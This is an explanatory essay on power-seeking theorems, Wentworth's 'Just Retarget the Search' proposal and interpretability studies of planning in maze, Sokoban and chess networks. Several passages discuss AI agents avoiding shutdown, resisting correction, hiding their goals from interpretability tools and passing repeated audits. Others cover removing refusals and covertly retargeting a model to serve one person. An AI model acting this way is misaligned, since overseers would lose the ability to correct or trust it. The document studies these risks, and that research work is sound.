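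Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of the argument a mathematical form. They measure the power of a state s by how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − r(s)]

V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward available from s. Subtracting r(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions provably make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

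Because real agents are rarely optimal, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, that changing a parameter can redirect the agent's choices from one set of outcomes to another.

### Counting goals in Pac-Man

Their first example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple, so going right gives him two possible outcomes instead of one.

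We can assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes in every possible order. A maximizer goes to the outcome with the highest value, a minimizer goes to the one with the lowest, and an agent with a fixed rule always goes left.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Stubborn rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right | Left | Left |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right | Left | Left |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right | Right | Left |
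| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right | Right | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left | Right | Left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left | Right | Left |

The maximizer goes right in four of the six orders because two of the three places for the 3 are on the right. The minimizer also goes right in four, because the same is true of the 1. The stubborn rule ignores the values, so rearranging them doesn't change where it goes.

Pac-Man also survives by going right. A dead or deactivated agent has only one future, while a working agent can usually bring about many, so the larger set of outcomes tends to require staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli call staying alive power-seeking because it keeps more options open to the agent.

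### The theorem

Let p(B | θ) be the probability that a decision rule picks an outcome in set B when its parameter is θ. In the Pac-Man example, θ is the list of three values. The orbit of θ is the set of all its rearrangements, so the orbit here has six members.

A rule is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n rearrangements that each turn every setting favoring A into an allowed setting favoring B. Different rearrangements must never produce the same setting. The theorem is that every orbit then satisfies

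number of settings favoring B ≥ n × number of settings favoring A

The proof matches each setting that favors A with n settings that favor B, and no two settings that favor A share a match. So if there are no ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the settings favor B. In Pac-Man, n is 2. One rearrangement swaps the values of the ghost and the cherry, and the other swaps those of the ghost and the apple. Together they turn the two orders that favor left into the four that favor right, so two thirds of the orders favor right.

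Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that settle for any outcome above a threshold, agents that usually but not always choose better outcomes, and agents that compare only a few randomly chosen options. A rule that picks an outcome at random also qualifies, since it is more likely to pick from the larger set at every setting, so the theorem can apply even to an agent with no goal.

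However, an agent isn't always more likely to make the choice that gives it more options. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives an example of two choices that can each lead to the same three outcomes. The first choice gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent pick between two gambles, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that maximizes average value makes the first choice if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and the second choice if it prefers the second outcome to the first. If its values are random, it is equally likely to make either choice, even though the second offers more options.

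### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. The player has five first moves, one of which is down. If the reward depends only on the first move, a maximizer chooses something other than down in at least four fifths of the rearrangements.

Suppose, though, that every first move except down is fatal. An agent that values the moves themselves will usually die, whereas one that values where it ends up will usually survive. Both agents are retargetable, but only the second tends to preserve its options. The argument for power-seeking therefore applies only to agents whose goals concern outcomes.

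Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent playing a video game and rewarded for what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Leaving the first room makes far more final screens possible, with different rooms, scores and collections of items. If the agent could reach 1,000 times as many final screens by leaving as by staying, then an agent that maximizes its reward would leave in at least 1,000 of every 1,001 ways of rearranging the rewards among the screens.

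The guarantee is much weaker when a designer rewards items, which is more likely than assigning a separate value to every screen. In one case, the first room contains a key and a nearby room contains a sword. If a trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two rewards makes the agent leave for the sword. This shows only that at least as many reward assignments make the agent leave as make it stay. The true share that make it leave could be higher, but the huge ratio came from treating every screen as a separate goal.

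Retargetability also depends on the agent's skill. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the game's first room, so no reward could send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, an algorithm built for exploration, can reach much more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally produce more retargetable agents. They wrote in 2022 that the agents of the time couldn't learn the complex behavior needed to resist deactivation, which is less reassuring now that agents can carry out long tasks.

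### From a count to a prediction

In a dissertation, Turner (2022) concluded from the theorems that most possible goals conflict with ours, and that an intelligent agent would therefore very probably resist correction. Getting from "most goals" to "very probably" requires an assumption about how the agent gets its goal.

When the goal really is random, the count can be a good guide. Beal and Smith found an example in chess programs that scored positions at random. Programs that looked further ahead still beat those that didn't, because they tended to choose moves that left them with more legal moves later. Such moves led to more positions, so the highest score was more likely to be among them.

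Developers and users don't choose goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list means that three quarters of the rearrangements favor a crime, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to commit one. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad says that designers may find it hard to choose a safe goal, but that showing this requires a separate argument.

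The objection shows that the count shouldn't be read as a probability, but it doesn't show that deliberately chosen goals are safe. Most things people want agents to do require the agents to be running, so deliberately chosen goals could favor staying on even more often than random ones. A designer may want an agent to stay on. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a robot mapmaker that should prevent its own deactivation.

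Thorstad's analogy also assumes that the person has a stable character. A language model's behavior can be much easier to change. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen3-30B Instruct for behavior such as avoiding shutdown and copying itself. The rate was 81.69 percent when a short addition to the prompt encouraged such behavior and 2.82 percent when one discouraged it. Both additions were chosen for their effect, so neither rate shows what most prompts would do. As with behavioral foundation models, being easy to steer helps both developers and attackers.

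Safety fine-tuning aims to make a model's refusals as unresponsive to a new target as the rule that always goes left. Removing those refusals makes the model more retargetable in the theorem's sense, but it will seek power only if doing so helps it reach the new target.

The reward used in training also may not become the agent's goal. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this. They suggest that different rewards would train different internal goals, but label this as speculation. Thorstad objects that the suggestion goes well beyond what they proved. Research on emergent misalignment supports part of the suggestion, since changing the training data can change a model's character. But the results look like shifts toward a few familiar kinds of bad character rather than arbitrary changes to its values.

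Turner has since become more critical of the early work and considers one extension of the theorems mathematically correct but irrelevant to alignment in practice, because reward functions aren't goals and real policies aren't optimal. Turner thinks the 2022 theorem applies better to realistic agents because it doesn't assume they are optimal.

The count can also depend on how a designer represents shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Designers could then easily neutralize a dangerous agent by giving it access to Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might regard Dreamland as little different from being off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its choices. This seems more plausible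 for an agent that values features of the world, since it could value thousands of nearly identical states equally.

### From keeping options open to taking control

Even an agent that avoids shutdown may not want to control people. Thorstad separates three easily confused claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other people and the law. Power in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and those goals could include helping people. Thorstad also cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

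To show that capable models understand such limits, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o said no and explained why. This is weak evidence about agents, which often use tools to carry out harmful tasks that they refuse in conversation.

Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. The argument applies to an agent that maximizes average value and has random goals, with every rearrangement of its values equally likely. Such an agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first keeps open everything the agent could do under the second and adds something new. If the first option expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and may accept some risk to do so.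 Survival fits this description fairly well, because a surviving agent can usually still choose to do nothing.

In most real choices, an agent gains some options and loses others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking of power can settle all such choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. The scores below are the chance of a good outcome.

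| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are good, one is bad | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome is good, nine are bad | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The first agent prefers to rule out an outcome and the second prefers to make one more likely, so predicting an agent's choice requires some knowledge of its goals.

This problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it chooses. Almost any agent in Tarsney's model would want absolute power, unless it already expected to do very well or seeking that power would require giving up too much. The theory is therefore more worrying for a system with a realistic chance of overpowering everyone else than for one among many rivals of similar strength. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and notes that one agent's power need not come at another's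 expense. Suppose several friends all want the same pizza, but each would defer to anyone who asked for something else. Each friend then has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### When the goal is a short vector

For a behavioral foundation model, the parameter θ would be the goal vector z. The theorem doesn't automatically cover such an agent, because rearranging the numbers in z may not redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Suppose every feature is zero when the agent is off, and the agent can raise any one feature without changing the others while it is running. With z = (−1, −2), being off is best, because raising either feature would lower the score. Swapping the numbers gives (−2, −1), and being off is still best.

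Changing the signs has a larger effect. If even one number in z is positive, the agent can score above zero by staying on and raising that feature. With random signs, being off is best in one case out of four when z has two numbers, and in one out of 1,024 when it has ten. In this simplified setting, a carelessly chosen or corrupted vector would almost always give the agent a reason to keep running.

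An operator can still choose one of the exceptions, for example by making the "off" state the target. The count covers the whole space of vectors, so it is a reason not to choose them arbitrarily, but it doesn't show whether a particular vector is dangerous. To find out, the operator would have to examine what the agent does with that vector, including whether it can prevent a shutdown and has learned that doing so would raise its score. Someone who wants an agent to seek power needs only one vector that has this effect, however rare such vectors are.

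## Could retargeting be used to align an AI?

If a small change can point a capable agent at a harmful goal, the same kind of change might point it at a good one. John Wentworth proposed this strategy, which he called "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a network represent and compute. Many alignment proposals combine a complicated training scheme with the hope that interpretability tools will improve. Wentworth argues that with good enough tools, a developer could skip the scheme and set the AI's goal directly.

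### The problem it would solve

Training adjusts a network to score well on a measure the developer chose. That measure has to reflect what people want, a requirement researchers call outer alignment. A reward based only on deliveries doesn't meet this requirement, because a delivery robot would lose no reward for breaking vases.

The trained system also has to pursue what the measure rewards, a requirement researchers call inner alignment. Suppose a delivery robot is trained only on deliveries to doors with red signs. It might learn to seek red signs, and nobody would notice until the wrong door had one.

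Inner alignment is a particular worry if the network learns to plan. The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it runs its own optimization, for example by comparing possible plans and choosing the one that best serves an internal objective. Training produces that objective without anyone specifying it, and it may differ from the reward.

### Two assumptions and three steps

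Wentworth would intervene on the internal objective itself. The proposal assumes that the AI has an internal concept of something its developer would be happy for it to pursue, such as human values, the user's intentions or corrigibility (being open to correction). It also assumes that training has produced a retargetable search, an internal planning process that would work for many goals if its target changed. Such a search can be written as

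plan = Search(M, g)

where M is the AI's model of the world and g is its current target. The developer would find the concept they want, g*, then find the search, and then connect the two by rewiring the search or setting its input:

Search(M, g) → Search(M, g*)

This is like changing z in a behavioral foundation model, except that here no one designed the input, so someone would have to find it among billions of weights.

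If retargeting worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because the developer would set the objective directly. It would leave outer alignment unsolved. Wentworth counts this as progress because he thinks other proposals tend to move the hardest part of the problem around without removing it.

Wentworth also lists several complications. No single concept in the AI may match the target, so the developer might have to build it from several. They would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was only partly formed, or the AI might be misaligned before the first edit. Wentworth wouldn't trust the method on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic.

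### Would the AI have the right concept?

Wentworth expects a usable concept because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which, according to *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023), holds that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. By 2022, Wentworth was working on a mathematical account of abstraction as an independent researcher (AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, 2022).

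*The Plan* (2025), one of Wentworth's yearly research updates, explains the idea with a box of gas. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so even a superintelligent observer would soon lose track of them. Only the number of molecules, the volume of the box and the total energy stay useful for prediction. A human and an alien who studied the gas should therefore settle on the same quantities, even if their minds were very different.

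Human values may not be a natural concept in the way that the energy of a gas is. A commenter on the 2025 update objects that concepts such as love and humor may be natural only for minds built like ours. How our values would develop as we learned more also seems to depend on how our minds work. The commenter concludes that an AI with a different design would need an indirect target, such as whatever people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The commenter doubts that an AI would form a simple concept of such a target on its own.

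In his 2022 post, Wentworth partly allows for this by guessing that the user's intentions, or imitation of a human, would be easier than human values to express in an AI's concepts. Language models also learn from human writing, so they are more likely than an alien to represent human concepts. The probes could still detect harmful requests after fine-tuning had weakened refusals, which is evidence that chat models represent something like harm. But sorting requests into two groups is much easier than guiding long plans in unfamiliar situations.

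Retargeting the search was a central step in Wentworth's typical hopeful scenario in *The Plan* (2023), and it still was at the end of 2025. Abstraction remained the main obstacle. The 2025 update describes one solid mathematical result to build on and says the next is still unknown.

### Where good plans come from

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the other assumption. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah calls retargeting an interesting baseline but expects the systems that matter probably won't contain a retargetable search. One reason is that search is less efficient than heuristics, or learned shortcuts. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then most of the work is coming up with those plans.

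Suppose the quality of plans follows a bell curve and an AI can rank them perfectly. The best of 10 random plans is then about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million is about 4.9. An AI that started with better ideas could make up the difference without comparing 100,000 times as many plans.

Retargeting might change only how the AI ranks its plans. If training has taught it to come up with ways to make money, after the edit it might choose whichever money-making plan best fits its new target.

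Wentworth replies that heuristics can be general too. A* search, a standard method for finding routes, gives each partial route a score:

score = steps taken so far + estimated steps remaining

This estimate is called a heuristic, and one way to get it automatically is relaxation, which means solving an easier version of the problem with some constraints removed. In a maze, for example, one can ignore the walls and measure the straight-line distance to the target. This method relies on the layout of space and isn't tied to any particular destination.

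For example, suppose a robot's charger is two squares to the east, behind a wall, and the shortest route around it takes six steps. A door is two squares to the west with nothing in the way. One robot's heuristic is the distance ignoring walls, and another's is the memorized true distance from every square to the charger. Someone then changes the target from the charger to the door without changing either heuristic.

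| Heuristic | Estimate with the charger as target (true distance 6) | Estimate with the door as target (true distance 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ignoring walls | 2 | 2 |
| Memorized distances to the charger | 6 | 6 |

The memorized distances are better for reaching the charger, since they lead the robot around the wall without wrong turns. Once the goal changes to the door, they are worse than no heuristic, because they still favor squares near the charger. As Shah points out, retargeting an A* search means changing the heuristic as well as the goal. The distance that ignores walls is less accurate, but it works for the door as soon as someone enters the door's position.

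Training that rewards efficiency on a single goal should favor memorization, but memorizing takes much more memory when there are many goals. In a maze with 100 squares, storing the distance from every square to one target takes 100 entries, while storing the distances to every possible target takes 10,000. So the dispute depends partly on how varied the AI's training is. In behavioral foundation models, a network learns estimates that adapt to a goal vector, though those estimates represent some rewards imprecisely.

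Wentworth also expects subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources, to work as general heuristics. The power-seeking theorems concern these same subgoals, so an AI that was easy to retarget because it relied on them might also be inclined to seek power.

### The chess engine

Another commenter on the post argues that the fastest optimizers are too specialized to retarget, and gives the example of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. If someone wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its code for the rules and for looking ahead would still work. But its method of evaluating positions would have to be replaced, because it estimates the chance of winning, and a player can be winning with no pawns. Its tables of solved endgames would also have to be recomputed.

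By analogy, an AI could have an accurate concept of human values and still be bad at predicting how its actions would affect them in the long run. It would need to learn to make these predictions separately, and until it did, it might lose out to AIs pursuing goals they had trained for.

The reply is that an AI as specialized as Stockfish wouldn't be a general agent, and general agents pose most of the risk. Developers want systems that can handle tasks they weren't trained on, and heuristics tied to one task don't help with that. The commenter answers that a general agent needn't be equally good at everything. For example, people can pursue almost any goal, but they are much better at seeking status than at building giant cubes of iron.

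If developers could retarget every powerful AI, it might be enough for those AIs to pursue human values inefficiently. But if some AIs kept their original goals and were much more efficient than the retargeted ones, that advantage could be decisive. The commenter expects the efficiency gap to be more like the one between modern deep learning and the methods it replaced, rather than a factor of ten.

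*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the reply about generality. It describes a blocked position that a person can easily see is a draw but Stockfish scores as clearly winning for White. Engines with blind spots like this still beat the best human players, and one of them, Komodo, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down. A similarly lopsided AI could be dangerous in a field such as computer security without being general enough to retarget.

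### Which search to change

Shah also asked where the target would be. If an AI uses search as a tool, some other part of it must choose what to search for, and that part is the one that needs aligning. If the whole AI is a single search with a single goal, training is likely to fill it with shortcuts for that goal.

Wentworth describes a search that calls itself to solve subproblems. For example, a planner trying to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice might first try to list hotels, and then, as a smaller subproblem, get their phone numbers. Each subproblem needs its own target, and holding them all fixed would severely limit the planner. The developer would therefore change only the target of the outermost call, which all the other calls serve.

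Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether retargeting would work on a person, given the tools to read and edit a brain. Shah expected that it wouldn't. Wentworth thought it would, since people already take on new jobs and work out how to do them. But he thought the result would be very unlike a normal human, because most people act largely on habit, while the edited person would single-mindedly pursue one target. If an AI is similar, retargeting its search could remove the competing habits that had kept its behavior moderate.

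Shah accepted that a network could learn such a search and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but expected real systems to depend more on knowledge specific to their training. The dispute is hard to settle by argument, partly because "search" is vague. *Searching for Search* (2022) starts from systems that choose outputs using an explicitly represented objective, but acknowledges that researchers have little idea which algorithms networks learn. Testing particular networks for internal planning is a better guide than argument.

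### Hidden goals and imperfect targets

Even if the search exists, an AI that understood what its developers would do if they discovered its goal might have a reason to hide it. The tools would then have to find the goal despite the AI's efforts to conceal it. One suggestion, though a very expensive one, is to run the tools almost continuously from the start of training, so that developers see the goal before the AI can disguise it.

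An AI's intentions could be hard to identify even if it wasn't hiding anything. Researchers can find out how a network represents dogs by showing it pictures of dogs, but another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* notes that they can't bring out an AI's own intentions just by showing it the right input.

Reading a target is also easier than rewriting it. Evan Murphy suggests in the same discussion that developers who found a bad target might have to restart training with different settings and check the target again. Retraining could work even if the AI's heuristics were too specialized to retarget, because the new model would learn heuristics for its new goal.

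But repeated checks can be misleading. Suppose half of all training runs produce a bad goal, and the tool misses one bad goal in ten and never raises a false alarm. A developer who restarts until the tool finds nothing wrong will still end up with a bad goal 1 time in 11. Among models with bad goals, any that can hide them are the most likely to pass.

Shah prefers more complicated schemes partly because they can use weaker interpretability tools. In a debate between two AIs, for instance, one might show a human judge that the other's activations concern pathogens. That could be useful evidence even if nobody could locate either AI's goal. Retargeting needs tools that can find both the search and the concept, so partial progress may not help it much.

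A developer with perfect tools would still have to choose the target. A concept that works well in ordinary cases may fail in strange ones, and a powerful planner is likely to find those because it considers plans nobody has tried. If the target is the AI's concept of a satisfied user, flattery might fit that concept as well as good work does. The AI also keeps learning, which can change the concept after the developer has connected it to the search. Early in training, the AI may not have the concept at all.

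### What a prompt already does

Users can retarget a chatbot without interpretability tools by giving it a new task. After OpenAI introduced its o-series models, which reason at length before answering, one participant in a discussion argued that much of AI's future ability might come from generating many attempts and selecting the best. Changing the prompt, or the component that judges the attempts, would then redirect all that ability.

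Shah agreed that prompts make current systems easy to retarget, but didn't take this as evidence that the systems contain a search with an explicit goal. If prompts kept working all the way to superintelligence, Shah would conclude that alignment had never been much of a problem. "Just Retarget the Search" is meant for the case where alignment is a substantial problem.

A prompt relies on the model's tendency to follow instructions, so a model with a hidden goal could follow them only when doing so served that goal. An edit to the search would replace the goal itself and wouldn't need the model's cooperation. Emergent misalignment shows that this difference matters in practice, since the models involved gave harmful answers to harmless requests.

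### A slot for anyone's goal

If a developer could give an AI a good goal by editing one separate part of it, anyone else with access could use that part to give it a bad one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a more general version of this argument in *Misalignment or misuse?*, which is about AGI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work. An AGI with goals its developers didn't intend could take control from humanity, but one that reliably did what its operators wanted would give them enormous power, which they could use to dominate everyone else. Catastrophic misuse would be much harder without alignment, because nobody could get an uncontrollable system to carry out a long plan.

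Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the conflict between aligning an AGI and preventing its misuse is inescapable in principle. If an AGI served the interests of everyone who could be harmed, there would be nobody whose interests it could ignore. But many alignment techniques work for any target, so someone with access to the system can use them to overwrite a good one. Corrigibility has the same weakness, since someone else can repurpose a system that accepts correction. They call their conclusions speculative and examine only a few techniques, mainly training on feedback and editing a model's internal representations.

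Applying the argument to Wentworth's proposal in "Just Retarget the Search" is an inference. The original argument doesn't cover the proposal, and Wentworth's post considers a developer who picks the wrong target by mistake, not an attacker who picks a harmful one on purpose. But the steps of the proposal support the inference. The hard part would be finding the search and working out how to write targets for it. After the developer had done that, an attacker who knew the method would only have to point the search at a different concept. There is a precedent in research on how refusals work, which also produced a way to remove them with few resources.

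Retargeting a model's search could do more damage than removing its refusals. A model without refusals still takes its tasks from whoever is using it, but a model whose search was aimed at one executive's intentions could serve that person across long and varied tasks, which is the hardest part of creating a secret loyalty.

An explicit target would help defenders because they would know where to look. An auditor who could read the slot that holds the target might detect a change that would be very hard to find if spread across billions of weights. A company could also require several people to approve any new target. Both safeguards work only if the slot controls everything the AI pursues and the auditor examines the same copy that customers use.

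Developers could instead try to make the target hard to change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see promise in research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behavior stable and is less directly open to misuse. They also suggest that a highly capable agent with a goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed. But a system that nobody can redirect will keep even a badly chosen goal, so locking out attackers could also prevent a developer from fixing a mistake.

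This is one reason they put more weight on governance. Outside risk assessments, customer checks and less racing between developers could reduce the danger from both misalignment and misuse. But customer checks wouldn't protect an open-weight model with a known target slot.

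## Do trained networks contain a search that can be retargeted?

Researchers have looked for planning inside networks that solve mazes, push boxes, play chess and write verse. Good evidence for a retargetable search would be that researchers can read a plan or a target from a network's activations and edit the target, and that the network then pursues the new target about as competently as the old one.

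Reading information from a network with a probe is the easiest test and gives the weakest evidence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but the model needs no plan to produce them. Editing the information is a harder test because it shows whether the network uses it.

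A plan also differs from a search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A search generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best.

### Cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million weights that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

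In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, the researchers used three measures of distance to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to get there. The network therefore had at least two goals, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

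About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each 16 by 16. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

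The researchers then chose a square in the maze and set a single activation in one channel to a high value, at the grid position corresponding to that square. The network often went toward the chosen square, in some mazes instead of going to the real cheese.

They measured how well this worked by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These averages describe single moves, so the chance of completing a whole path without a mistake falls as the path gets longer. A network that made each correct move with a probability of 0.647 would complete a ten-step path without a mistake about 1.3 percent of the time, compared with about 2.6 percent at 0.695.

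Results also varied a lot around these averages. Squares near the usual route to the top-right corner were easier to target than squares far from it, so the network's existing tendency to head for that corner still influenced where it went. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

Another set of edits each worked in only one direction. Mini and colleagues made a "cheese vector" from the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked only when they added it.

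Wentworth writes a plan as Search(M, g), where M is the network's model of the world and g is its goal. The single-activation edit seems to change M rather than g. The network acts as if the cheese were somewhere else, but its goal is still to reach the cheese.

### Reading and editing a plan

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry activations from one step to the next, to play the game. The networks had no built-in model of the game, but they solved more levels when given extra time before their first move, which suggested that they were planning.

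Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of the same design, with 1.29 million weights, and used probes to look for its plan. One probe read the activations for each square and predicted the direction in which a box on that square would next move. It correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. The plan became longer and more accurate during extra thinking time. The network sometimes walked in circles before touching a box, apparently to gain thinking time. Making it wait six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles.

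To test whether the network used this plan, the researchers edited it. Let h be the activations at a square and p the direction that the probe uses to detect a future move, such as "up". The edit is

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's reading, h·p, to at least α. The researchers also set the readings for the other directions to zero, then counted how often the network made the move they had written in. In a more lenient "best-case" test, they counted an edit as successful if any of the alternative directions worked without obviously trapping the box.

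| What the edited probe predicts | Average success | Best-case success |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The intervention in the last row comes closest to editing the network's current objective, and it had the smallest effect. The probe for the next target was much less accurate than the one for box directions, so the network may represent its next target in a way the probe missed.

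When the researchers stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. The intervention had temporarily changed the network's plan, but not its goal of solving the level.

### Making the agent take the long way

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether an edit could change behavior over a whole level. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. The network normally took the short route.

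Their edit adds a probe's direction, w, to the activations at a square, g:

g′ = g + w

On the short route, w was the vector for "never", meaning that the agent would not step on that square or would not push a box off it. At the start of the long route, w was the vector for the direction in which the agent or the box had to move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The researchers repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

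| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with random directions varied widely between sets, but the probe directions did much better on average. In the examples Bush and colleagues examined, the network's internal plan changed along with its behavior. This is good evidence of competent pursuit, since the agent had to follow the new plan all the way to a solution.

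However, the levels were simple, and Taufeeque and colleagues needed their more precise edit to see an effect on difficult levels. The edits also changed only the agent's route, and it still had to put every box on a target.

### How the network extends a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) were able to read the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store parts of paths. For example, a high value at one square of a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Direct edits to the box channels changed the agent's move as intended 86.3 percent of the time, slightly better than the best-case result with probes. For the agent's own path, the rate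 rose from 20.7 to 53.2 percent.

The network's weights show how it builds a path. It extends short segments one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. If a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can grow. When two paths lead away from a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

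To test the erasing step, the researchers changed the negative values to positive ones. This kept the neighboring part of the path from fading in 85.1 percent of cases in the channels for distant moves and 48.9 percent in the channels for moves coming up soon.

In 2024 the team concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing the values of several plans. The later work found competing paths and a mechanism for choosing between them, and it describes the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer. But the choice depends largely on which path connects first. When the researchers gave the network two partly built paths, each two squares short of the target, it chose one of length 13 over one of length 7. Training had penalized every extra step, but the network had no separate score for path length that would have made it prefer the shorter path.

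This could still count as search under a loose definition, but the location of the goal matters more for retargeting. The goal of putting boxes on targets seems to be built into the weights that start and stop paths, so someone who wanted the network to push boxes into corners would probably have to rewrite those weights. The team found the same main mechanisms in four other networks, but all had the same design and played the same game. They can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

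### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without the search program. The network has 109 million weights and chooses a move after processing the board once. The study used 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker one couldn't.

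Their main method was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for one square into its run on the original board. The square where the player's second move would end was unusually important. Patching it in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. In the same layer, patching the most damaging ordinary square would have lowered it only to about 37 percent.

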